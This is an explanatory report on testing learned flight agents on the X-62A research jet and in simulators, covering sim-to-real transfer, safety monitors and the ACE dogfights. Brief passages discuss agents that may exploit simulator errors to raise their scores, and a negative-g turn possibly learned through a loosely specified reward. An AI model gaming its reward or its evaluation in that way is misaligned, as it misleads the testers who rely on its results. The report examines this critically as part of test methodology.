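In a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Greco (2026) compared training algorithms and rewards on toy models, then moved to the JSBSim flight simulator with realistic actuator limits and safety constraints. The Air Force test pilot Gregory Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, wrote an F-16 simulator in fewer than 300 lines of code. Its agent must fly through a tunnel about a mile and a half long and four wingspans across. The task is very different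 from combat, but a developer can change the agent's sensors or goal within days, whereas teams may need months to learn a full air-combat simulator.

In more detailed simulations, engineers build the flight model from measurements of the real aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses such a model of the X-62A to test a safety monitor on a learned controller. The model's builders took flight-test data at various speeds and heights, fitted a simple set of equations to each condition, and joined the sets together. The combined model includes the time delays that simpler models leave out. But it interpolates between the measured conditions, so it has the same gaps as the flight-test data.

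ACE's teams next went through software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop simulation, according to Search. The first runs the software meant for the aircraft on ordinary computers, where it flies a simulated aircraft, and the second runs it on the type of computer the aircraft uses, which receives simulated sensor readings. An Air Force and MIT team took a new kind of network through the whole process to live flight in six months. Have Remy, a later missile-evasion project on the X-62A, also moved its best agents through low-, medium- and then high-fidelity simulators.

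Simulation run only on the computers used for training can miss problems that appear on other hardware. Lockheed Martin's engineers gave identical inputs to identical networks on different graphics processors and got outputs that differed by about one part in a million. They suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently. At 50 decisions a second, these differences grew until some wins turned into losses. The engineers solved the problem by retraining the networks with inputs cut to six decimal places and outputs cut to two.

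Moving an agent from one simulator to another is a useful test. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) lists the transfer from learning environments to military simulators as an open difficulty and calls for common standards. Their institute, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, had already designed a training system with interchangeable simulators. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023) presents greater robustness as a hoped-for benefit of training agents in several simulators with different characteristics.

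In *BVR Sim*, Sun (2026) trained an agent only on a simulated F-16, then tested it in long-range fights in four other types of aircraft without retraining. It won 45.5 per cent of its fights on average. The agent chose only heading, altitude, speed and when to fire, while a controller adapted to each aircraft moved the control surfaces. Switching aircraft would probably be much harder for an agent that moved the control surfaces itself.

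### Domain randomization

No simulator matches the aircraft exactly, so developers often train the agent in many slightly different ones. Before each simulated flight, the program draws new values for physical constants such as mass, drag and delay. The agent has to learn a policy that works across the whole range, and the developers hope that the real aircraft lies somewhere inside it. They call this method domain randomization. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that gives the highest average reward,

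$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[\sum_t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi, \xi\right]$$

where $\xi$ is the set of physical constants, $P$ is the distribution from which the program draws them, and $r_t$ is the reward at each step. Lockheed Martin's engineers listed this method as future work after the trials. Have Remy's engineers later used it to prepare agents for the X-62A.

Recent papers on small aircraft give the ranges used in simulation. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the thrust, drag and inertia of simulated racing drones by 10 per cent either way and their mass by 5 per cent, and delayed the controls by up to 40 milliseconds. The agents then flew real drones without further training. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied drag by 50 per cent either way. The racing team had accurate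 models of its drones, while the aerobatic team estimated drag roughly from quantities such as cross-sectional area. The less engineers know about a constant, the wider its range has to be. But a wide range limits performance, because an agent that must cope with very different amounts of drag cannot take full advantage of the actual amount.

Even if each uncertain constant probably lies inside its range, at least one of them may lie outside. Suppose an aircraft has ten such constants, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of lying inside its range. The chance that all ten do is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent. Training also maximises average performance, so an agent can do well overall and still fail in an unusual combination of conditions, such as a heavy aircraft with slow controls. Testers have to try such combinations separately.

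Engineers can only vary the simulation conditions they have thought of. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent that flew a real interceptor after training in simulation with variations of up to 30 per cent. An early version also received the time since the start of the engagement, which stayed small in simulation because each engagement was short. In the real flights, the agent ran continuously while a human operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off. The elapsed time soon exceeded every value from training, and the agent behaved unpredictably. The researchers removed the input, which had not helped the agent. Varying drag or mass would not have revealed the problem, because it came from the way people ran the test. A safety pilot in the X-62A also connects and disconnects the agent in flight, so its developers have to watch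 for the same mistake.

### Errors that the simulator and the agent share

Only simulation can run enough fights to find rare faults reliably. Shield AI reports running millions of dogfights a day in training. At that rate, a developer could try each of the 1.6 million starting conditions counted earlier in about a day. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 fights would appear about ten times in a million simulated fights, but almost certainly not in ACE's 21 flights. Testers can also simulate situations that would be too dangerous to try in the air, such as an opponent who ignores the minimum separation.

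Simulation can also reveal unusual behaviour. The interceptor's agent constantly swung the aircraft's nose from side to side, even in level flight. The researchers guessed that the movement helped it find a target it had lost sight of. The swinging occurred in the simulator as well as in the air, so a tester who watched the simulation would have known about it before the first flight.

If an agent completes a million simulated fights without a violation, the rule of thumb above gives a violation rate of no more than three in a million. But this figure applies only to fights in that simulator, against those opponents. Suppose the simulated aircraft responds to a pull on the stick with a time constant of 0.3 seconds, and the real one with 0.5. In the simulator, the agent learns to pull out of a dive at the last possible moment, and it stays above the minimum altitude every time. In a real dive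 at 500 feet per second, the slower response would take the aircraft about 100 feet lower, below the minimum. Another million simulated fights would not reveal the problem, because the simulator has the same error in testing as it had in training.

Varying the time constant in training would solve this problem if someone suspected it. A second simulator might expose it if its builders did not use the same faulty measurements. Otherwise, engineers need data from the aircraft. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called it critical to fly the agents "to validate the difference from the simulator to live flights". Shield AI also found that simulation and live flight did not match one-to-one. Each flight measures the difference only under the conditions flown, so engineers must still judge how large it could be under other conditions.

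## The first flights and dogfights in a full-size fighter, 2022 to 2024

ACE's engineers began checking their simulator results in flight on 9 December 2022, when a pilot flew the X-62A over the Mojave Desert and handed control to an agent. Less than two hours later, the aircraft took off again with a completely different agent aboard, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023). By September 2023, agents were dogfighting a piloted F-16.

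### December 2022: virtual opponents

The Air Force Research Laboratory had spent about $15 million upgrading the X-62A. In the autumn of 2022, testers checked that the aircraft's own F-16 flight controls still worked with the new equipment aboard. They then checked how well the X-62A could imitate an MQ-20 drone, a Learjet 25 business jet and an F-16.

VISTA is itself an F-16, and its software made it fly like a simulated F-16. Chris Cotting, then the Test Pilot School's director of research, explained that this removes the quirks of one particular aircraft. The agents also flew the simulated F-16, which probably made it easier to move them from simulation to real flight. If the simulated F-16 resembled the one in the training simulator, VISTA's software was already correcting some of the differences that an agent would meet in an ordinary F-16 or a new drone.

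Two programmes shared the aircraft that month. ACE's agents fought at close range. Agents from Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO), a programme of the Air Force Research Laboratory, practised basic flying and navigation and fought one-on-one beyond visual range, where pilots find each other by sensor instead of by eye. All the opponents were virtual, so an agent that misjudged a pass could not collide with one, but it still had to stay inside the boundaries of the real test area.

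The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December. Breaking Defense reported about eight flights for ACE and roughly six for AACO, and dated the first flight to 9 December. The team had planned to start on 1 December, so the laboratory's dates probably cover the whole test period, including delays on the ground.

A second figure from that month, more than 17 hours of flight by an agent, has caused more confusion. It is almost certainly a total for several flights. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) worded it as if it were a single flight, and Trimble, in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*, wrote of a 17-hour period. But an F-16 does not carry fuel for 17 hours, and the flights took place over several days. Spread over 12 flights, 17 hours comes to 85 minutes each, a normal length for a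 fighter sortie. The total may overstate how long the agents flew, because a pilot has to take off, climb and land.

EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and Johns Hopkins APL supplied ACE's agents. On each flight the team flew many test points, varying the starting positions and the simulated opponents. The agents used simulated weapons.

### What differed from the simulator

In DARPA's announcement, ACE's manager, Hefron, said the team had no major issues but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results", and called this normal for a move from virtual to live flight. The announcement did not describe the differences or give their size, although they were the main scientific result of the flights.

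Shield AI has published one specific problem. In early test flights, pilots noticed that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb under which the permitted closing speed depends on the distance to the opponent. Shield AI gives no numbers, but the simplest rule of this kind would be

$$V_{\text{close}} \le \frac{R}{\tau}$$

where $R$ is the distance and $\tau$ is a fixed time. With $\tau$ at 10 seconds, an agent 3,000 feet away may close at 300 feet per second, but at 1,000 feet it must have slowed to 100. It then always has at least ten seconds before a collision at its present closing speed. An agent that held 300 feet per second all the way in would have just over three seconds left at 1,000 feet. Engineers built the pilots' rule into training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately in later tests.

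Shield AI cites this as an example of a mismatch between simulation and flight, but the simulator's physics may have been accurate. The agent had probably closed just as fast in millions of simulated fights, with no pilot aboard. An engineer could have measured the closing speed on the ground, but nobody knew that it mattered until a pilot in flight judged it too high.

### How a sortie runs

The person in the back seat is an F-16 instructor pilot with special training on VISTA. Only three people had that training at the end of 2022. The person in the front seat needs only a flight physical, but is usually an engineer or someone who oversees the agent. For the dogfights, the Air Force put pilots in both seats.

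The pilot flies the X-62A to the planned height and speed. The person in front loads the simulated F-16, and the pilot engages it. The person in front then picks an agent on a tablet, and one of the crew presses a button to give it control. Cotting described a menu of prepared patterns from which the crew picks the next one to fly. Crews could also change agents in the air to compare several on one flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that engineers loaded new agents from laptops beside the parked aircraft, and sometimes after take-off.

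Johns Hopkins APL built the software that connects agents to the X-62A, called the ACE Distributed Operations Manager (ADOM). ADOM contains the training rules, models the simulated weapons and keeps the pilots and the ground team informed. Using one connection for all the agents saves a great deal of work and makes their results easier to compare, but an error in ADOM could affect every agent at once. APL was also one of the four agent developers, so its software checked its own agent as well as the others against the rules.

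A run ends when it reaches the end of its test point or when someone calls "knock it off", the phrase pilots use to end a practice fight. The altitude and separation limits that Shield AI's agents had to respect in simulation served as knock-it-off criteria in flight. The safety pilot or a safety trip can also end the run by disconnecting the agent.

### New software by the next day

Over 21 flights, ACE's engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of what Kohler calls "flight-critical software", an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The War Zone reports that the agents were reprogrammed almost daily during the test periods.

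After a flight, engineers and test pilots review what the agent did. Engineers feed the recorded data back into the simulator, adjust the software and run it again. APL coordinates all the teams' changes, which can affect the agents, test points, control laws and network connections. The parked X-62A can serve as its own ground simulator, so the crew can try the new software on the same computers that will run it in flight. Cotting said the aircraft could fly twice a day.

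The line count is a poor measure of how much the agents changed, because retraining can alter every parameter in a neural network without changing any code, and engineers can rewrite thousands of lines of the interface without affecting the agent's choices. Training an agent from scratch probably took too long to fit between flights, since Falco needed five weeks in 2020. Overnight changes were more likely small adjustments, repairs to the surrounding software, or replacement agents that engineers had trained beforehand.

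At Shield AI's rate of millions of simulated fights a day, a developer could test a new version in about a million fights overnight. Checks that need people are slower, such as having a pilot watch the new version for behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. An AACO official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the safety trips let the team fly updated agents within hours without running into airworthiness problems.

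This speed came after a slow start. Search reports that flights for ACE involved dozens of organisations and took months of detailed planning, and that the whole effort cost tens of millions of dollars.

### September 2023: a piloted opponent

After another round of flights in April 2023, the team replaced the virtual opponent with an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Agents in the X-62A fought it for two weeks in September. Practice dogfights are dangerous even between human pilots. Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, pointed to dozens of mid-air collisions involving F-16s and F/A-18s over the previous few decades. Students at the school did much of the test design.

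In DARPA's video, Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, the deputy commandant, said that the build-up began with the agent defending, then attacking, and finally meeting the other aircraft nose to nose. This order makes sense because the starts differ in who controls the distance between the aircraft and how fast that distance can shrink. In the table, the closing speeds for the first two starts are illustrative, and the last is the figure Karlen gave.

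| Start | Who mainly controls the distance | Closing speed | Time to go from 2,000 to 1,000 feet apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent defends, with the piloted F-16 behind it | The human pilot | 100 mph | 6.8 seconds |
| Agent attacks from behind | The agent | 100 mph | 6.8 seconds |
| Nose to nose | Both | 1,200 mph | 0.6 seconds |

When the agent defends, it has to manoeuvre hard, but the human pilot behind it can see it and back off. This lets testers watch the agent manoeuvre near another aircraft before they trust it to judge distance. When the agent attacks, it is responsible for not overshooting, but both aircraft are still flying in roughly the same direction, so the crews have several seconds to react. When the aircraft meet head on, they close at their combined speed. Neither crew can do much in 0.6 seconds, so the agent has to plan a safe pass well before it gets close.

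The order only determines how a fight begins. A defender will often turn hard towards the aircraft behind it, and a few turns later the two may be pointing at each other. The team therefore needed its separation limits from the first defensive run.

The aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet in the September fights. That is four times the 500-foot minimum in ordinary practice combat and twice the 1,000 feet at which Shield AI says a fight had to stop. A speaker in DARPA's video reported that the agents broke no training rules in the campaign, and this separation helps to explain why. It also makes the fights weak evidence of what an agent would do near the distance limit.

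Kohler reports that no pilot had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron said the same of the earlier flights. Both statements cover only disconnections by pilots. The official accounts give no count of safety trips, which disconnect the agent automatically. How strongly the absence of pilot disconnections supports a claim of reliability also depends on how many hours the agents flew.

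### The flight count and the 1,200 miles per hour

The 21 flights almost certainly include the dogfights, though reports disagree. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that the X-62A completed 21 missions before the dogfights began. But DefenseScoop, citing the Pentagon's update, gives 21 as the total from December 2022 to September 2023, and The War Zone reports that the flights took place over three test periods. Defense News, which attended a briefing by Hefron and Valpiani, lists test periods in December, April and September, and the dogfights took place in the September period.

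The dogfight series was small. ACE made about eight of its flights in December 2022, which leaves about 13 for April and September together, so the two weeks of dogfights took at most a dozen or so flights, each with several engagements.

Karlen said that in nose-to-nose engagements "we got as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". It is unclear whether he meant each jet's speed or their closing speed, the rate at which they approached each other. Defense News took the figure as each jet's speed, and Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that the jets flew at Mach 2, roughly the F-16's top speed. No official account explicitly calls the 1,200 mph figure a closing speed.

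The geometry of a dogfight makes a closing speed much more likely. An aircraft in a level turn at speed $v$ and load factor $n$ follows a circle of radius

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\sqrt{n^2-1}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 600 miles per hour and 5 g, the radius is a little under a mile. At 1,200 miles per hour and the same load it is 3.7 miles, and two aircraft turning on circles that wide would soon lose sight of each other. Two jets meeting head on at 600 miles per hour each close at exactly 1,200. The Los Angeles Times' *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride* (2024), which carried the Associated Press's eyewitness report of a later dogfight, gives the X-62A's speed as more than 550 miles per hour. That fits well.

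### No published winner

Hefron and Valpiani declined to say how often the agents won. Hefron told reporters that the outcome was classified and that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing", according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Valpiani said only that the agents had "performed well in general".

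Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, was less reserved in December 2023. Describing a DARPA briefing on fights between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, he said, "The AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test." The Associated Press reported in May 2024 that some of the agents on the X-62A were already beating human pilots. Brandon Tseng, co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone that the company's fighter agent won 99.9 per cent of its engagements.

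Nobody outside the programme can check these claims. Kendall did not say whether the fights took place in the air or in a simulator. Tseng gave a percentage but not the number of fights behind it. Establishing a rate of 99.9 per cent takes thousands of engagements, so real flights could not have supported it.

Kendall attributed the advantage to reaction time. He said the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and an agent needs a microsecond. The microsecond figure is far too low if the agents worked as they did in the 2020 trials, where they sent commands 10 to 50 times a second. Their reaction time would then be at least 20 to 100 milliseconds. The difference still matters in a head-on pass, when the distance between the aircraft shrinks by more than 500 feet in 0.3 seconds.

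### Kendall's flight

Kendall's flight on 2 May 2024 lasted about an hour. The team had been testing for it since April. Johns Hopkins APL reported that its agents and those of other developers flew the aircraft both beforehand and on the day.

The U.S. Air Force wrote that agents responded to "a simulated threat" during a series of test points taken from a dogfight. The Associated Press's reporter watched a second, piloted F-16 act as the threat, and Shield AI also mentions a piloted F-16. The manoeuvres reached 5 g and brought the two jets within 1,000 feet of each other, half the closest distance of the previous September. The reporter was probably rounding the distance or repeating the separation limit that Shield AI describes, because flying closer than 1,000 feet would have broken that limit.

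The Air Force said that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the entire test flight. This presumably refers only to the manoeuvres, since a pilot usually flies the aircraft to the starting height.

After landing, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, though he added that humans would always oversee their use. The flight gave him little basis for that trust. He could feel whether the agent flew smoothly and kept its distance, but the X-62A faced only one opponent, agreed on in advance, and the agent never had to decide whether a target was hostile or an attack was lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in the same report, objects to leaving such decisions to "sensors and software".

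### The campaign as an experiment

Measuring how well an agent fights requires flying one unchanged version many times from the same starting positions, and having human pilots fly from those positions for comparison. By the usual statistical standards, it would take nearly 50 fights to show reliably that an agent with a 70 per cent win rate wins more than half the time. ACE had agents from at least four developers and changed the software almost daily, so few versions can have flown that many fights.

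Repeating a test matters more for a learned agent than for an ordinary autopilot. In *The AI Test Force*, Prince quotes Valpiani as saying that testers can ask a learning system for the same thing twice and "potentially get two completely different outcomes". One good run therefore doesn't show that the next run from the same starting conditions will also go well.

The opposing pilot also cooperated, even when trying to win. Both crews knew the starting position, obeyed the same training rules and stopped at the same limits. The agents had nearly perfect information, as in the 2020 trials. According to Search, an agent received the opponent's state directly, perhaps as fewer than 100 numbers, whereas a real sensor suite may deliver megabits of data every second. An enemy would not transmit its position and might jam the sensors.

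Outsiders cannot make up for these weaknesses by analysing the results themselves, because the programme's public statements leave out the number of engagements, the starting positions, the results for each agent and the size of the differences from simulation. DARPA's announcement of the dogfights, *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), is a few sentences long. Keeping secret who won is understandable, since an adversary could use that information, but it is harder to see why the number of safety trips would need the same protection.

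Asked about winning, Hefron said the team had set out to show "we can safely test these AI agents in a safety-critical air combat environment". This is a fair answer, and the design looks much better by that standard. The constant changes to the agents make it hard to judge any one of them, but they made the flights a more demanding test of the safety measures. The crew, the safety trips and the build-up had to cope with many versions of software from several developers, some of it only hours old, and nobody was hurt. Valpiani told Prince that the X-62A can carry software that may perform poorly while neither the aircraft nor its crew is "ever really at risk". The campaign supports this claim about the test method fairly well, although 21 flights is a small number.

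Officials have sometimes drawn a broader conclusion from the same flights. Kendall said in DARPA's video that they showed machine learning could safely fly dynamic combat manoeuvres. He has also said that ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force's programme for uncrewed jets that fight alongside piloted ones. Those jets will have no safety pilot aboard. Kendall has said that a human who tries to intervene in such a fight will lose it. If so, the safeguard that made the tests acceptable, a pilot ready to take over, could not be used in war.

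Hefron planned more matches against piloted F-16s in new scenarios, and later fights in which an agent and a human pilot would work together. DARPA and the Air Force also began converting ordinary F-16s so that testing would no longer depend on a single aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced that by July 2026 an agent was flying one of them.

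## Wider scenarios and more aircraft, 2025 and 2026

In ACE's dogfights, an agent flew one research aircraft against one opponent and received almost perfect data on the opponent's position. Since then, test teams have changed the task, the source of the target data, the software supplier and the aircraft, mostly one at a time. This applies the build-up approach to whole campaigns. If something goes wrong when an aircraft with a long safety record flies a new task, the engineers know to examine the new task first.

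| Campaign | Aircraft | Main change | Target or threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE dogfights, September 2023 | X-62A | (starting point) | One piloted F-16 |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | X-62A | Task: missile evasion | Simulated missile |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | X-62A | Sensor: live infrared data | One piloted T-38 |
| HAVE HOLIDAYS, April 2026 | X-62A | Supplier, safety software and computer chip | Not published |
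| VENOM, from mid-2026 | Standard F-16s | Airframe | Not published |
| AIR, planned | Several aircraft | Number of aircraft, and distance | Opponents beyond visual range |

### Missile evasion: Have Remy

Throughout 2025, graduating students of the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, on agents that dodge missiles. The project, Have Remy, was meant to produce a method for training and evaluating tactical agents, using missile evasion as the test case. Participants described it to the magazine Aerospace America, and Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) gives the company's account.

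The students defined a scenario that called for manoeuvres at the limits of the X-62A's flight envelope. Lockheed Martin's engineers then developed "dozens of different agents", according to Capt. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project. Training took hours and used billions of simulated missions, with randomised conditions so that the agents had to adapt. The best agents moved from a low-fidelity simulator to a medium-fidelity one and then a high-fidelity one, where students sat in the cockpit and watched them perform the manoeuvres planned for the real flights. At least five agents reached the aircraft, which made about six flights over Edwards in the autumn. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points across those flights.

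With billions of runs, luck has little effect on which agents score highest. But choosing the best of several dozen also favours any agent that raises its score by exploiting an error in the simulator. The later simulators can expose such an agent only if they do not share the error.

As in ACE, the crew picked an agent on a tablet and gave it control. The agent then reacted to a simulated missile. A run ended when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took over and either set up another run or landed.

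Neither account gives the number of runs that ended in each way. These numbers matter because when a run stops at a safety limit, it is unclear whether the agent would have escaped. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent dodges the missile 60 times, is hit 20 times and reaches a safety limit 20 times. Its success rate is 75 per cent if the analysts leave out the stopped runs and 60 per cent if they count them as failures. An agent that often flies outside its limits to escape would score much higher under the first method.

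### The negative-g turn

The crews mostly saw manoeuvres they expected, such as a half roll followed by a pull, or a weave. But Wu said the agents sometimes did things that fighter pilots "don't necessarily recognize as a traditional missile evasion technique". First Lt. James Wang, a flight test engineer in the front seat, described one case. A pilot normally banks left and pulls to turn left, but the agent banked right and pushed. This lifted the crew out of their seats, and the wide turn then became a dive.

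The manoeuvre is less strange as geometry than it was as an experience. For an aircraft with its nose near the horizon, at load factor $n$ and bank angle $\phi$ (positive to the right), the sideways and upward accelerations are roughly

$$a_{\text{right}} = g\,n\sin\phi, \qquad a_{\text{up}} = g\,(n\cos\phi - 1)$$

Reversing the sign of $n$ and rolling the aircraft by a further 180 degrees leaves both accelerations unchanged. For example, an aircraft banked 60 degrees right at −1 g accelerates at 0.87 g to the left and 1.5 g downward, exactly as it would if banked 120 degrees left at +1 g. Reaching the first position from level flight takes half as much roll. If the reward in training depended only on where the aircraft went, an agent could easily learn to take the shorter roll. This is a guess about the cause, since Lockheed Martin has not published the reward.

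The difference matters to the people aboard and to the aircraft's structure. Under negative g, blood moves towards the head and loose objects rise. An F-16 can take about 9 g in the positive direction but only about 3 g in the negative. Nobody has published the load in this turn. In Wang's account, the agent flew on from the turn into the dive, which suggests that no safety trip stopped the manoeuvre. If so, the agent surprised an experienced crew while passing every automatic check.

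The most important question for validation is whether the agent would make the same turn in the simulator from the same starting point. If so, the behaviour carried over faithfully, and the turn surprised the crew because nobody can watch more than a tiny share of billions of missions. Otherwise, some difference between the simulator and the aircraft produced the turn, which would be a failure of transfer even if the turn defeated the missile. Aerospace America's account leaves this open, but the team could probably have settled it, because Lockheed Martin says its engineers could recreate in simulation what the agents did in the air.

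The test team also needs a rule for unfamiliar behaviour, because an unconventional turn looks much like a fault in its first second. If the safety pilot disconnects the agent every time, the team will lose the most informative runs, but waiting leaves less time to recover from a real fault. The hazard analysis for Have Leash had included the risk that an agent could stay within its limits but wear out the safety pilot, and Wang called this flight "extremely nauseating".

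Engineers could forbid negative g or penalise it in training. Whether they should depends on the aircraft the agent will fly, because negative g can make a crew ill, while an uncrewed jet needs only a structural limit. An agent tuned for its testers' comfort might therefore perform worse if it is later used in an uncrewed jet.

*RFA #1*, Edwards Air Force Base's call for research on testing AI control of aircraft, says new methods are needed because of the "non-deterministic nature" of these systems. But the turn could have surprised the crew even if the agent were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, because nobody had a list of its outputs to consult beforehand.

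### What the claim of transfer rests on

Lockheed Martin says the test points demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". Wu, Wang and Matthew Beard, a Lockheed Martin manager on the project, told Aerospace America that their method had let the agents move from simulation to real flight. All these sources took part in the project, and neither account includes a measurement. For ACE, Shield AI at least published the kill and death rates that its agents had to reach in simulation before they flew.

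The participants stressed that they were not trying to find out whether the agents escaped every missile, since in some scenarios escape was impossible. They could have measured transfer in several other ways:

- **Motion of the aircraft:** Engineers feed the commands recorded in flight into the simulator and compare the two flight paths. This tests the flight model.
- **Choices of the agent:** They start a simulated run from the same conditions and compare the agent's commands with those it gave in flight.
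- **Outcome:** They compare how often the agent escaped, or by what distance the missile missed.

The company mentions "novel AI monitoring algorithms" that characterise how well the agents reproduced their simulated performance in flight. The team therefore seems to have measured transfer from simulation to flight, probably by comparing the agents' choices or results. Without the figures, outsiders cannot tell how large a difference the team accepted as success.

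Comparing outcomes would have been the weakest test, because each agent flew only 20 runs if five agents shared 100 test points equally. An agent that escapes 80 per cent of the time could succeed in anywhere from 13 to 19 of 20 runs by chance, so a fall to 65 per cent in the real aircraft could easily go unnoticed. Comparing individual runs is much more informative because every second of flight provides a measurement.

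The gap between simulation and flight was also fairly narrow for these agents. The missile was simulated both on the ground and in the air, so only the aircraft, its computers and their delays were new. The gap was even narrower if the crews had the X-62A imitate a simulated F-16, as it did for ACE. The Aviationist points out that evading a real missile may involve flares, chaff and jamming as well as hard turns, but the participants describe only manoeuvres.

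The Aviationist also could not determine whether the team had alternated between flying and retraining or had gone through the stages once. Lockheed Martin says its engineers could develop, debug and test an update within hours and send it to the aircraft. If they changed the agents between flights, the 100 test points are divided among even more versions, and the earlier results are weaker evidence of how the final agents perform.

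### HAVE HEAT and the infrared sensor

About six months later, the school replaced simulated target data with a working sensor. In April 2026, agents from Skunk Works intercepted a piloted T-38, a small jet trainer, using the Legion Pod, an infrared search-and-track sensor mounted on the X-62A. The agents made 27 intercepts in eight flights. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) contrasts this with earlier tests that had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. Real sensor data made the input harder for the agents to handle, but the flying was easier because interception is a simpler task than a dogfight.

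An infrared sensor finds an aircraft by its heat and sends out no signal of its own. It measures the direction to the target well, but, unlike radar, it does not measure distance directly. Software can estimate the distance by watching how the direction changes as the fighter moves. If the fighter travels a distance $b$ across the line of sight, and the error in the measured change of direction is $\sigma$ radians, the error in the estimated distance $R$ is roughly

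$$\Delta R \approx \frac{R^2\,\sigma}{b}$$

With an angular error of a thousandth of a radian, about a twentieth of a degree, and one mile of sideways travel, the distance estimate is off by about 0.1 miles at 10 miles and 1.6 miles at 40. These numbers are only an illustration. The Legion Pod's data were classified, and the published accounts do not explain how the agents obtained the distance to the T-38. The formula also assumes that the target flies straight while the software tracks it, and the estimate can be much worse if the target turns.

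Sensor data also arrive late. If a target crosses at 600 miles per hour and its recorded position is half a second old, the target is 440 feet from where the agent's input places it. Cloud can hide the target, or the software can confuse it with another warm object. When the software loses the target, it still has to give the agent some number. If it repeats the last known position or enters a zero, the agent may face a combination of inputs that never occurred in training.

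Engineers can add random errors and delays to the simulator's target data, but reproducing how the errors depend on the agent's own flying is harder. A hard bank can put part of the aircraft between the sensor and the target. The agent then loses the track, and its reaction may make the problem worse. When the target data come from a simulation or a radio link, the agent's turns do not degrade them, so training on such data does not teach the agent to keep its target in view.

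Flying against a real aircraft lets engineers separate sensor errors from the agent's mistakes. If the T-38 recorded its own position by satellite navigation, engineers could subtract that position from the sensor's estimate to find the sensor error at each moment. They could then run the agent in simulation twice, once with the sensor data and once with the true positions. If a bad turn disappeared with the true positions, the sensor data would be the cause; otherwise, it would be the agent's mistake.

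Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) quotes Ron Fehlen, who heads Skunk Works, as saying the tests showed that its AI can "effectively and reliably" turn sensor data into action. The flights are good evidence that the AI can do this, but not that it does so reliably. The release reports 27 intercepts but not the number of attempts, and it does not define the "tactical intercept position" that the agent had to reach. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about one in ten. The accounts also do not mention whether the T-38 tried to get away.

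### HAVE HOLIDAYS: other suppliers' software

In the same month, the school used the X-62A to test parts from several suppliers. The official account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, lists a third-party agent, "enhanced safety rules" to keep the aircraft within limits set by its operator, and a new chip for processing sensor data. The team finished all ground testing for both this campaign and HAVE HEAT within three months.

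A Ukrainian news site gives more detail in InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), which draws on a report that the Air Force's 412th Test Wing published on 13 October. According to this summary, HAVE HOLIDAYS consisted of at least four tests:

| Test | What the team added |
|---|---|
| HAVE BALLDROP | An agent from xFACTOR, an Air Force Research Laboratory programme |
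| HAVE DREIDEL | Safety software from 3Laws Robotics |
| HAVE THANKS | BirdBox, an open software platform that helps sensors recognise targets |
| HAVE SANTA | NorthPole, an IBM chip, which ran Lockheed Martin's Supermassive simulator to calculate many flight paths at once |

InternetUA calls the xFACTOR agent the first on the aircraft from outside the programme's traditional prime contractors. Small companies such as EpiSci and PhysicsAI had already supplied agents for ACE in 2022, so the claim can be true only in a narrower sense. The novelty was probably in how the team connected the new parts. Kohler says they used the aircraft's open mission computer, which suppliers other than the prime contractor can write software for.

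Testing the new parts separately makes it easier to trace a fault to one of them, but reveals less about how they work together. If each of the four can be present or absent, there are 16 configurations, and testing the parts one at a time covers only five, including the original aircraft. The pairing of agent and safety software matters most. If an agent was trained without the safety software, its commands were never changed during training, and it may respond to changes by repeating the same command or flying along the edge of the limit. Good results with one agent therefore do not show that the same safety software will work as smoothly with another.

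### Radar, and a queue for the aircraft

Both April campaigns prepared for the Mission Systems Upgrade, which will give the X-62A a PhantomStrike radar from the defence company RTX, more computing power and modern data links. Researchers will be able to use the radar and the Legion Pod together to study how agents combine sensor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. Testers will also have to check how the software chooses between sensors that disagree.

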